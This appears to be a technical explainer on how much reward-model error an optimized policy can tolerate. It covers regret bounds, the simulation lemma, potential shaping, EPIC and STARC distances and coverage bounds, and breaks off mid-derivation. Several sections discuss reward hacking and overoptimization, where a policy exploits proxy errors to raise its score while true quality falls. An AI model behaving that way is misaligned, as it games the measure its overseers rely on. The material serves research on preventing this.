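# How much reward model error an optimized policy can tolerate

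## What reward error, regret and failure mean

A reward model is a function that scores how good a system's outputs are. Developers use one when they can't specify what they want or measure it easily. They then train or select the system to get high scores, so the reward model's errors carry over into the result. How much error is tolerable depends on how one defines error and a bad result, and researchers define both in several ways.

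### Policies, rewards and preference training

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. The true reward r∗(x, y) measures how good the output really is, and usually nobody can observe it. The reward model r̂(x, y), also called the proxy reward, is a substitute that the developer can compute. Some reward models are neural networks and others are hand-written rules. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even automatic checks of mathematics and code are proxies, since unit tests are always incomplete and answer checkers usually skip the intermediate steps.

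Most learned reward models come from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions and collect human judgements about which of two outputs is better. They fit a reward model to those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts and the last stage used 31,000. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into a probability of preference:

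P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Stating the size of an error requires choosing a zero point first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

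In the usual language-model setting, an episode has a single step, in which the policy produces a complete output for a prompt and the reward model scores it. The value of a policy, J(π), is then the average true reward of its outputs. Theorists often fix one prompt x and drop it from the notation.

A traffic controller or a robot needs the older and more general setting, the Markov decision process. At each time t the world is in a state s_t, the policy picks an action a_t, a reward follows, and the next state depends on both, partly by chance. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

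J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Small errors can add up over many steps, so bounds on the discounted sum of rewards carry a factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this setting but multiplies the sum by 1 − γ to bring it back to the scale of one step. In one of its examples, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed.

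### Three measures of error on four outputs

Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs. The reference policy, meaning the policy before any optimization, produces them with the frequencies in the second column below. Two reward models score these outputs. The "spiked" model is exact on three outputs and badly wrong on the rarest, while the "blurred" model is somewhat wrong on all four.

| Output | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Spiked model | Blurred model |
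|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 19% | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 1% | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Maximum error | | | 8 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.64 | 1.63 |
| Pairwise error | | | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Maximum error is the largest gap between r̂ and r∗ on any output, however rare. Mean squared error averages the squared gap over outputs drawn from the reference policy, so the spiked model's error of 8 on D adds only 1% of 8², or 0.64. Pairwise error is how often r̂ and r∗ disagree about which of two outputs drawn from the reference policy is better, where a pair counts as half a disagreement if only one of them scores the outputs equally. The blurred model ranks A and B in the wrong order, and that pair comes up 30% of the time.

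So the blurred model is better by maximum error and worse by the other two measures. A policy that always returns the highest-scoring output would return C, the best output, under the blurred model and D, the worst, under the spiked model.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that mean squared error can also be tiny while pairwise error is large, and vice versa. A reward model that returned double the true reward would order every pair correctly, but its mean squared error on the table above would be about 31. For the opposite case, the paper uses a reference policy that produces an excellent output with probability p and otherwise one of many poor outputs whose true rewards lie within ε/2 of each other. The reward model adds or subtracts ε at random, so its mean squared error is ε², which can be arbitrarily small. But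 when two poor outputs are compared, the noise determines their order half the time and gets it wrong in half of those cases, so the pairwise error is at least (1 − p)²/4. These mistakes do little harm, since the swapped outputs are almost equally good.

Sriraman and Block also prove that, if rewards have no upper limit, a pairwise error near zero can go with an arbitrarily large loss of true reward, because an ordering doesn't show how large the gaps are. They therefore judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons its outputs win against a reference output, which pairwise error does control.

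Practitioners mostly report accuracy, which without ties is one minus the pairwise error. Accuracy depends on the outputs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks use a fixed collection of outputs, whereas training applies the reward model to whatever the current policy produces. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found in synthetic experiments that accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

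### How far a policy has moved

The spiked model's bad score for D hardly matters while the policy rarely produces D, so we need to measure how much a policy has changed. The density ratio of an output is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio over the new policy's outputs. A policy that always returns D has a density ratio of 100 at D, so its coverage coefficient is also 100, while the coefficient for always returning C is about 5.3. Always returning D also raises the spiked model's mean squared error from 0.64 to 64, which is why bounds that start from average error include the coverage coefficient.

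KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio instead. It is zero when the two policies are identical and about 4.6 for the policy that always returns D. During training, developers commonly subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward model's score to keep the policy near its starting point.

Best-of-N changes the policy without training by drawing N outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues give the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N and is only about 10 at N = 60,000.

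### The two-term bound on regret

Regret is the true reward of some good comparator policy minus that of the optimized policy. Write π_c for the comparator, π_o for the optimized policy, and Ĵ for average score under the reward model. Adding and subtracting the scores gives an identity:

J(π_c) − J(π_o) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π_o)] + [Ĵ(π_o) − J(π_o)]

The optimized policy scores at least as well as the comparator on the reward model, or the optimizer would have done better to return the comparator. The middle bracket is therefore zero or negative, and dropping it leaves

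regret ≤ (how much r̂ underrates the comparator's outputs) + (how much r̂ overrates the optimized policy's outputs)

If the comparator always returns C in the table, the bound for the spiked model is 8, because the model rates C correctly and overrates D by 8. The actual regret is 7. The blurred model underrates C by 1, and C appears in both terms, so the first term is 1, the second is −1, and the regret is zero. A constant added to every score cancels in the same way, so it doesn't matter here that reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point.

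If the optimizer stops short of the comparator's score, the regret bound grows by the shortfall. If training includes a KL penalty, the optimized policy need only match the comparator on score minus penalty, which adds at most β times the comparator's KL divergence to the bound.

Both terms are errors of the same reward model, but the second is harder to keep small. The first is the average error on the comparator, a policy chosen without using r̂. The second is the average error on a policy chosen using r̂. Suppose ten outputs have equal true reward, and r̂'s error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected error on any given output is zero, but the top-scored output is overrated by 1 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times.

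Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it to work on auctions in the early 1970s. The effect can occur without noisy data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where past treatments are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the line fitted to them slopes upward. Choosing the treatment with the highest predicted outcome gives a treatment of 1, where the real outcome is zero, even though the line's mean squared error on the past data can be arbitrarily low.

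Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of the bound for any choice made by maximizing a stand-in objective. The first term is a minimum over all options, so it is small if at least one reasonably good option is not seriously underrated. The second term is the largest overrating of any option, so one bad overestimate among millions of options is enough to make the bound large. They show that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller one holds in every case. They also expect real tasks to come close to the worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and limited data leaves most policies poorly known. They argue that this is plausible but don't prove it, and the argument is weaker if the optimizer stays near policies that the data covers.

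*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same drift in language models. Human labels cover the kind of output the reference policy tends to produce. As optimization proceeds, the policy can move to other kinds of output, where the reward model is inaccurate, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

### What counts as failure

Best-of-N with the spiked model shows how much turns on the definition. The comparator here always returns C, for a true reward of 8.

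| N | Average score on the spiked model | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 7.10 | 6.78 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 7.81 | 7.12 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 8.16 | 6.70 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 8.63 | 3.56 | 4.44 |

Theorists usually count a policy as failing when its regret exceeds a chosen limit, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) does. With a limit of 1, only the row for N = 9 passes. The first row fails although no optimization has taken place, so a large regret is not necessarily caused by reward model error. Whether a policy fails also depends on the comparator, and almost any policy passes if the comparator is weak enough.

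Experimenters tend to look for a peak in true reward. In the table, true reward is highest at N = 9 and then falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured it with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the true reward because human labels cost too much. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning score, but the score is the wrong target. A policy past the peak can still earn much more true reward than the reference policy, as it does at N = 20.

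*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter requirement for the reward model. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Even the blurred model fails, because moving from B to A raises its score and lowers the true reward. Since nearly every proxy fails this requirement, it is little use for deciding how much error to accept.

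Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward below what the reference policy already achieved, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the reward model to correlate positively with the true reward over what the reference policy does. Without this condition, the negative of the true reward would count as a hacked proxy, even though it was never a reasonable proxy. The spiked model easily meets the condition, with a correlation of about 0.87, but the true reward under best-of-N still drops below the reference policy's 5.33 from N = 48 onward.

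For this reward model, the largest acceptable N is 9 if failure means passing the peak, 13 if it means a regret above 1, and 47 if it means doing worse than the reference policy.

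## Errors bounded everywhere, and large errors that do no harm

The two-term bound depends on how much the reward model overrates the optimized policy, which isn't known until the optimization is over. A limit on the maximum error avoids this problem, because if r̂ is within ε of r∗ on every input, it is within ε on any input the optimizer finds. But the limit is hard to establish, and it can be far too pessimistic, because some reward models with enormous errors lead to exactly the right policy.

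### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the value of one policy in two Markov decision processes, a real one and an inaccurate model of it. Suppose at first that only the rewards are wrong. The policy then visits the same states with the same probabilities in both processes, and they differ only in what each step pays. That difference is at most ε at the first step, γε at the next after discounting, then γ²ε, and so on:

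|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Since this holds for every policy, r̂ underrates the comparator by at most ε/(1 − γ) and overrates the optimized policy by at most the same amount. The two-term bound becomes

regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the value of any policy is off by at most 1, and regret is at most 2. With γ = 0.999, the limit on regret rises to 20, but the largest possible total rises to 1,000, so the limit is still 2% of that total. The usual language-model setting has only one step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears and regret is at most 2ε.

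A problem with one state and two actions comes close to this limit. The true reward is 0.519 for action a and 0.500 for action b. The reward model gives 0.509 for a and 0.510 for b, so both errors are 0.01. An optimizer that maximizes r̂ always picks b and loses 0.019 per step, or 1.9 in total. The bound therefore can't be made much tighter without further assumptions. The true reward could be any function within ε of r̂, and some methods choose a policy based on the worst of these functions.

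### Reward errors and transition errors

An agent that learns a model of its environment can also get the transitions wrong. Let ε_T be the largest total difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, which means that the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong states. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma as

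value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The square comes from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). A wrong transition therefore affects all later rewards, whereas a wrong reward affects only one. If the model puts ε_T/2 of the transition probability on the wrong next state, it can mistake a state worth nothing for one worth 1/(1 − γ), which changes the value by up to γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The same error can recur at every step, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

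With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the transition part of the lemma allows a value error of up to 49.5 out of a possible 100, while a reward error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 1. With ε_T = 0.05, the transition part allows 247.5, which is more than the possible 100, so the bound gives no information.

Lobel and Parr found where the old proof gives too much away. It lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at each step, and over many steps this adds up to more than all of it. They track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps, and obtain

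value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

If the rewards are exact, the new bound gives 33.1 where the old one gave 49.5, and 71.2 where the old one gave 247.5. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the new bound exactly. In the true model, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the faulty model, that state gives a reward of 1 − ε, and each step has a probability of ε_T/2 of moving to a state that gives no reward. Setting ε_T to zero in their formula gives ε/(1 − γ), the same as the reward part of the old lemma, so that part was already as tight as possible and the improvement comes entirely from the treatment of transition errors.

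The distinction matters for agents that train inside a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. A learned reward model scores the imagined sequences of events on which such an agent practises. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern over a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting. Under its assumptions, the error in the total reward grows with H² for transition errors and with H for reward errors.

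Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two kinds of error for environments where the next state isn't random. They assume that the next state, the reward and the action all change gradually as the state changes, at rates of at most L_f, L_r and L_π. Their bound is

value error ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

where ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The formula requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so that small deviations die out. With γ = 0.99, L_f = 0.8, L_π = 0.2 and L_r = 1, a unit of dynamics error counts about 24 times as much as a unit of reward error.

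Timor and colleagues tested the inequality on 525 small simulated problems, and it held in all of them. The bound was about 65 times larger than the actual error in the median case and almost equal to it in the closest case. The constants are also a poor guide to how many transition samples to collect per reward sample. On one family of problems, the median ratio calculated from them was nearly 2,000 times too high.

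Reward error was also easier to reduce than dynamics error. In a synthetic control task, ten times as much data cut the reward model's held-out error by a factor of about 9 and the dynamics model's by only about 1.3. Some advantage is expected, because a reward is one number and a next state consists of many. But the size of this advantage was measured on only one task, in which randomly initialized networks defined both the rewards and the dynamics. The advantage is probably not as large for human preferences, which are harder to label than the output of a small network.

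Timor and colleagues point out that ε also doesn't distinguish random errors from recurring ones. If the errors are random noise with an average of zero, drawn afresh each time the agent receives a reward, they leave the average update correct for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and more practice runs reduce the extra variance. Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. The simulation lemma has to allow for recurring errors, as in the example with actions a and b.

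### When the best policy stays the same

A small enough error changes nothing at all. Let e be the largest error in the value of any policy, and let the gap be the true value of the best policy minus that of the next best. The best policy's score under r̂ is at least its true value minus e, and any other policy's score is at most its true value plus e. So the best policy still scores highest if

2e < gap

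By the simulation lemma, if the reward model's error is at most ε everywhere, optimizing against it still finds the best policy whenever that policy's true return beats the next best by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). In the example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a lead of more than 2 points out of 100 is enough.

The condition makes sense only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Among randomized policies there is no gap, because a policy that follows the best one 99.9% of the time is almost as good. Considering only deterministic policies loses nothing here, because every finite problem has at least one optimal deterministic policy.

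Even so, the gap is often tiny in a large problem, because the next-best policy may differ from the best only in a single state that the agent rarely visits. If the condition fails in that case, the optimizer may choose the next-best policy, which is nearly as good, and regret still stays within 2e.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. The blurred model from the earlier table has a maximum error e of 1.5, so 2e is 3, but the best output, C, beats B by only 2. The condition therefore fails, and the simulation lemma allows a regret of up to 3. Yet the blurred model still gives C the highest score, so the regret is zero. Its errors on C and B are both −1, so they cancel when the two scores are compared.

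### Large errors that leave every ranking intact

Errors of any size can cancel in this way. Adding 1,000 to every reward, or multiplying every reward by 50, produces a large maximum error but does not change how policies rank in a continuing process.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a much larger family of harmless changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

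r̂(s, a, s′) = r∗(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the agent receives for entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the starting state's potential is left, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policy doesn't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the argument to all policies, whose values shift by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state.

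For example, a robot can stand at Start, Door or Goal, with Door between the other two. It starts at Start and at each step stays put or moves to a neighbouring place. Once at Goal, it stays there. The true reward is 1 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. One reward model adds shaping with a potential of 100 at Door and 0 elsewhere. Another adds a bonus of 0.25 for every move from Start to Door, perhaps because the designer wanted to encourage progress.

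| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Door | 0 | 90 | 0.25 |
| Door to Start | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Staying at Door | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Door to Goal | 1 | −99 | 1 |
| Maximum error | | 100 | 0.25 |
| Limit on regret from the lemma | | 2,000 | 5 |
| Actual regret | | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the shaped reward, walking straight to Goal earns 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9, exactly its true value, and a round trip from Start to Door and back earns 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Under the reward with the bonus, walking to Goal earns 1.15, but shuttling between Start and Door forever earns about 1.32, so the robot never reaches Goal and loses all the true reward it could have earned. The error of 0.25 ruined the policy even though the error of 100 did no harm. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of hand-written rewards to additions that, like this bonus, aren't potential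 shaping.

The converse of their theorem is that any change other than potential shaping and positive rescaling leads to a worse policy in some environment. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't count on any other kind of error being harmless.

Tasks that end need an extra condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode can end. In these tasks, even adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is best. If the robot's episode ended at Goal and every earlier step gave an extra reward of 1, the robot would do better never to finish. For a language model that produces a single output and stops, the final potential is zero, so shaping only subtracts a number Φ(x) that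 depends on the prompt alone. Training on comparisons also leaves this number undetermined.

If the environment is known, it is also harmless to redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to two equally likely outcomes that each give a reward of 1, the rewards can be changed to 2 and 0. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) restate their earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and such redistribution turns one into the other.

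They also describe the opposite problem, in which a tiny error does as much harm as possible. If the true reward is any nontrivial function multiplied by 0.001 and r̂ is its negative, the two are almost equal at every point but rank all policies in opposite orders. The simulation lemma still holds, because the true values of policies differ so little, but optimizing r̂ selects the policy with the lowest true value. Whether an error of 0.01 is small or large therefore depends on the range of true values that policies can reach.

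A simple way to repair the lemma is to replace r̂ with whichever equivalent version is closest to r∗ and use that version's maximum error. This works because r̂ and any shaped or rescaled version of it lead to the same best policy. For the shaped reward in the table, this error is zero, and so is the bound. Finding the closest version is difficult, however. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried a similar search in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using an average distance rather than a maximum. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, one set of comparisons took 31 hours, and the search gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards.

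### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that needs no search. It converts each reward function to a standard form that shaping does not affect, then compares those forms.

The conversion uses averages over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. For a transition from s to s′, it subtracts the average reward for leaving s from the reward, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts γ times the overall average reward. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for this transition and the average reward for leaving s by 1, so the two changes cancel. Changes to the potential of s′ cancel in the same way. In the robot example, with averages taken over all nine ordered pairs of places, the calculation for the move from Door to Goal is as follows.

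| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the move | 1 | −99 |
| Subtract the average for leaving Door | −0.33 | +69.67 |
| Add 0.9 times the average for leaving Goal | 0 | +27 |
| Subtract 0.9 times the overall average | −0.10 | +2.90 |
| Standard form | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The distance depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, measured over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions:

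D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling a reward doesn't change D either. D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. With uniform coverage, the distance from the true reward is 0 for the shaped reward and about 0.12 for the reward with the bonus.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if one policy is optimal for r∗ and another for r̂, then

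regret ≤ 16K‖r∗‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r∗‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K caps the density ratio, so at every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. Uniform coverage guarantees that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

The bound holds for any transition probabilities, so it covers environments in which nobody has tested the reward model. But it is loose. K is at least 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 160‖r∗‖D, which doesn't rule out a robot that never reaches Goal at a distance of 0.12. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and uniform coverage, the multiplier of ‖r∗‖D can reach 1.3 million.

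EPIC was more informative in practice than these constants suggest. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models for a maze task in several ways, then trained policies on each. The model fitted to reward labels was at an EPIC distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and the one fitted to preference comparisons was at 0.069. Policies trained on them earned −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. Two models from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour, were at 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned about −27 and −31. After the researchers moved the maze's wall, the first two models still led to much better returns (−6.3 and −5.0) than the other two (about −23 and −29), although the model fitted to preferences now did better than the one fitted to labels. The experiment covered only a few reward models in one simulated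 task, and the researchers knew the true reward, so they could measure each model's distance from it.

### STARC

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to the way EPIC's bound measures regret. ‖r∗‖ can be enormous even when all policies earn nearly the same return. If the shaped reward in the robot example were the true one, ‖r∗‖ and the bound would both be 190 times larger, although the differences in return between policies would be unchanged. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

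STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and is a family of distances, each built in three steps. The first removes both potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among the outcomes of an action. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π and replace the reward with

E[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where V is the value of following π and the average runs over next states. This is how much better it is to take action a and then follow π than to follow π from the outset, a quantity that neither change can affect. The next step divides the result by its overall size, which removes scale. The last measures the distance between the two standardized functions.

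With one prompt and four outputs, calculating this distance means subtracting each reward function's mean over the four outputs, dividing by the square root of the sum of squares, and taking half the straight-line distance between the results. The blurred model from the earlier table is then 0.19 from the true reward and the spiked model is 0.76 from it, where 1 would mean exact opposites. This reverses their order by mean squared error, because the distance weights all four outputs equally even though the reference policy rarely produces D.

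The theorem for STARC covers any change of policy that the reward model approves of, and optimal policies are only a special case. If r̂ scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance

where U depends on the environment and the version of the distance but not on the rewards. The blurred model illustrates why the wider scope matters. Full optimization against it costs nothing, but replacing a policy that returns B three times in four and C otherwise with one that always returns A leaves the score at 5.5 and cuts true reward from 6.5 to 4. That is 36% of the range between the worst and best outputs, and training that stopped early could end up there. For the spiked model the worst such change, from C to D, costs the entire range.

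Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance times the range. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both kinds of bound agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy makes each transition. Removing the harmless differences reduces each reward function to a direction, and the angle between two directions controls how much value under one reward can be lost by optimizing the other.

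One experiment tested how well these distances predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC most comparable to it. Because the rewards were random and the environments were small and random, these correlations are weak evidence about carefully trained reward models.

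Estimating the distance was less successful in a larger environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling gave a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and an equivalent reward that differed only by shaping. The correct distance was 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward would be at 2. The estimates ranked five reward functions in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate to certify that a reward model was safe to optimize. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

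### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, which requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent picks better actions more often but not always. Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to study how wrong such an assumption can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one.

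Under the standard assumptions, even a slightly wrong discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for a slight error in the transition probabilities. For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping. Behaviour doesn't reveal which potential is present, so the method may choose a very large one, which cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. The robot's shaped reward is harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.85 the robot does best to walk to Door and stay there, for a total of about 33, while going on to Goal would earn less than 6.

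Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. An agent with a very weak preference behaves almost the same as one with the opposite preference, equally weak, since both choose nearly at random. A tiny error in the record of the agent's choices can then reverse the inferred reward. These theorems rule out a general guarantee that nearly correct assumptions give a nearly correct reward, but they show only that bad cases exist. A person with strong preferences and a long record of choices may be far from any such case.

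### Why language models have no such guarantee

Using any of these bounds requires showing that r̂ is close to r∗ everywhere, apart from the harmless differences. A computer can check every transition in a small gridworld with a known reward. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) has about 10^470 possible 100-token outputs for each prompt, and finding the true reward of any one of them takes human judgement.

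Testing a sample of outputs can't establish that errors are bounded everywhere. If a developer checks 10,000 outputs from a policy and finds no error above ε, larger errors probably affect less than about 0.03% of what that policy produces, but the test puts no limit on how large those errors are. If the reference policy produced the spiked model's output D once in a million times, a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and an optimizer that searched hard enough would still find it.

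Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to demonstrate this. It matches the true reward in their maze except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Measured on transitions from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of the two good learned models. On transitions from an expert it was 0.00005, because the expert never goes near the spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as bad as the worst result in the experiment. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which does reach the far side of the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. Choosing a mixture with broad enough coverage is harder for text than for a maze, because nobody knows in advance which unusual outputs it should contain.

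In physical control tasks, smoothness can replace exhaustive testing. If the reward changes slowly from one position of a robot arm to the next, a test at one position gives information about nearby positions. Gleave and colleagues extend their bound to continuous environments by assuming this kind of smoothness. Rewards for text are much less smooth. Adding the word "not" to a piece of medical advice can turn a good answer into a dangerous one, and if the assumed limit on how quickly the reward changes were high enough to allow such jumps, the bound would be useless.

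Preference data also constrain large reward gaps poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 means that people choose the better output 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. Telling the two gaps apart would take hundreds of comparisons of the same pair of outputs, but training sets typically contain only a few per pair. A reward model could therefore be off by 5 on such a pair and still fit the data almost perfectly.

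A developer can estimate the average error on outputs from an existing policy. Even Timor and colleagues, who generated the true reward for their synthetic environment, measured average squared error on held-out transitions as a practical substitute for the maximum error in their theorem.

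## Errors that are small only on average

Developers can at least estimate the average error on reference outputs. But a mistake that barely affects this average can determine all of the reward an optimized policy receives, as with the spiked model earlier.

### One output in 10,000

Suppose the true rewards of a reference policy's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores these outputs correctly except for an overrated set, which comes up once in 10,000 draws. Outputs in this set are worth 0, but the reward model scores them 1, higher than any other output gets. The reward model's mean squared error is 1²/10,000 = 0.0001, so its root mean squared error is 0.01.

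A small test would probably miss the overrated set, and even a test large enough to find it would give a root mean squared error of only 0.01, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1.

A policy that maximizes the score produces only outputs in the overrated set and gets no true reward. The smallest change to the reference policy that confines it to this set multiplies the probability of each output in the set by 10,000 and reduces the probability of all others to zero. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This can be a subtle change for a language model, because over a 500-token output it is equivalent to making each chosen token about 2% more likely than under the reference policy.

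### The coverage bound

The average error of any policy π can be bounded using two quantities: the mean squared error on reference outputs and the policy's coverage coefficient. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on output y, and w(y) the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Multiplying and dividing by π_ref(y) turns an average over the new policy's outputs into an average over reference outputs, a step that statisticians call a change of measure:

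E_π[e] = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) w(y) e(y) = E_ref[w e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_ref[w e] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] × E_ref[e²] )

The last factor is the mean squared error, ε². The other is the coverage coefficient C, because weighting w² by π_ref gives the same sum as weighting w by π. So

average error under π ≤ √(C × ε²)

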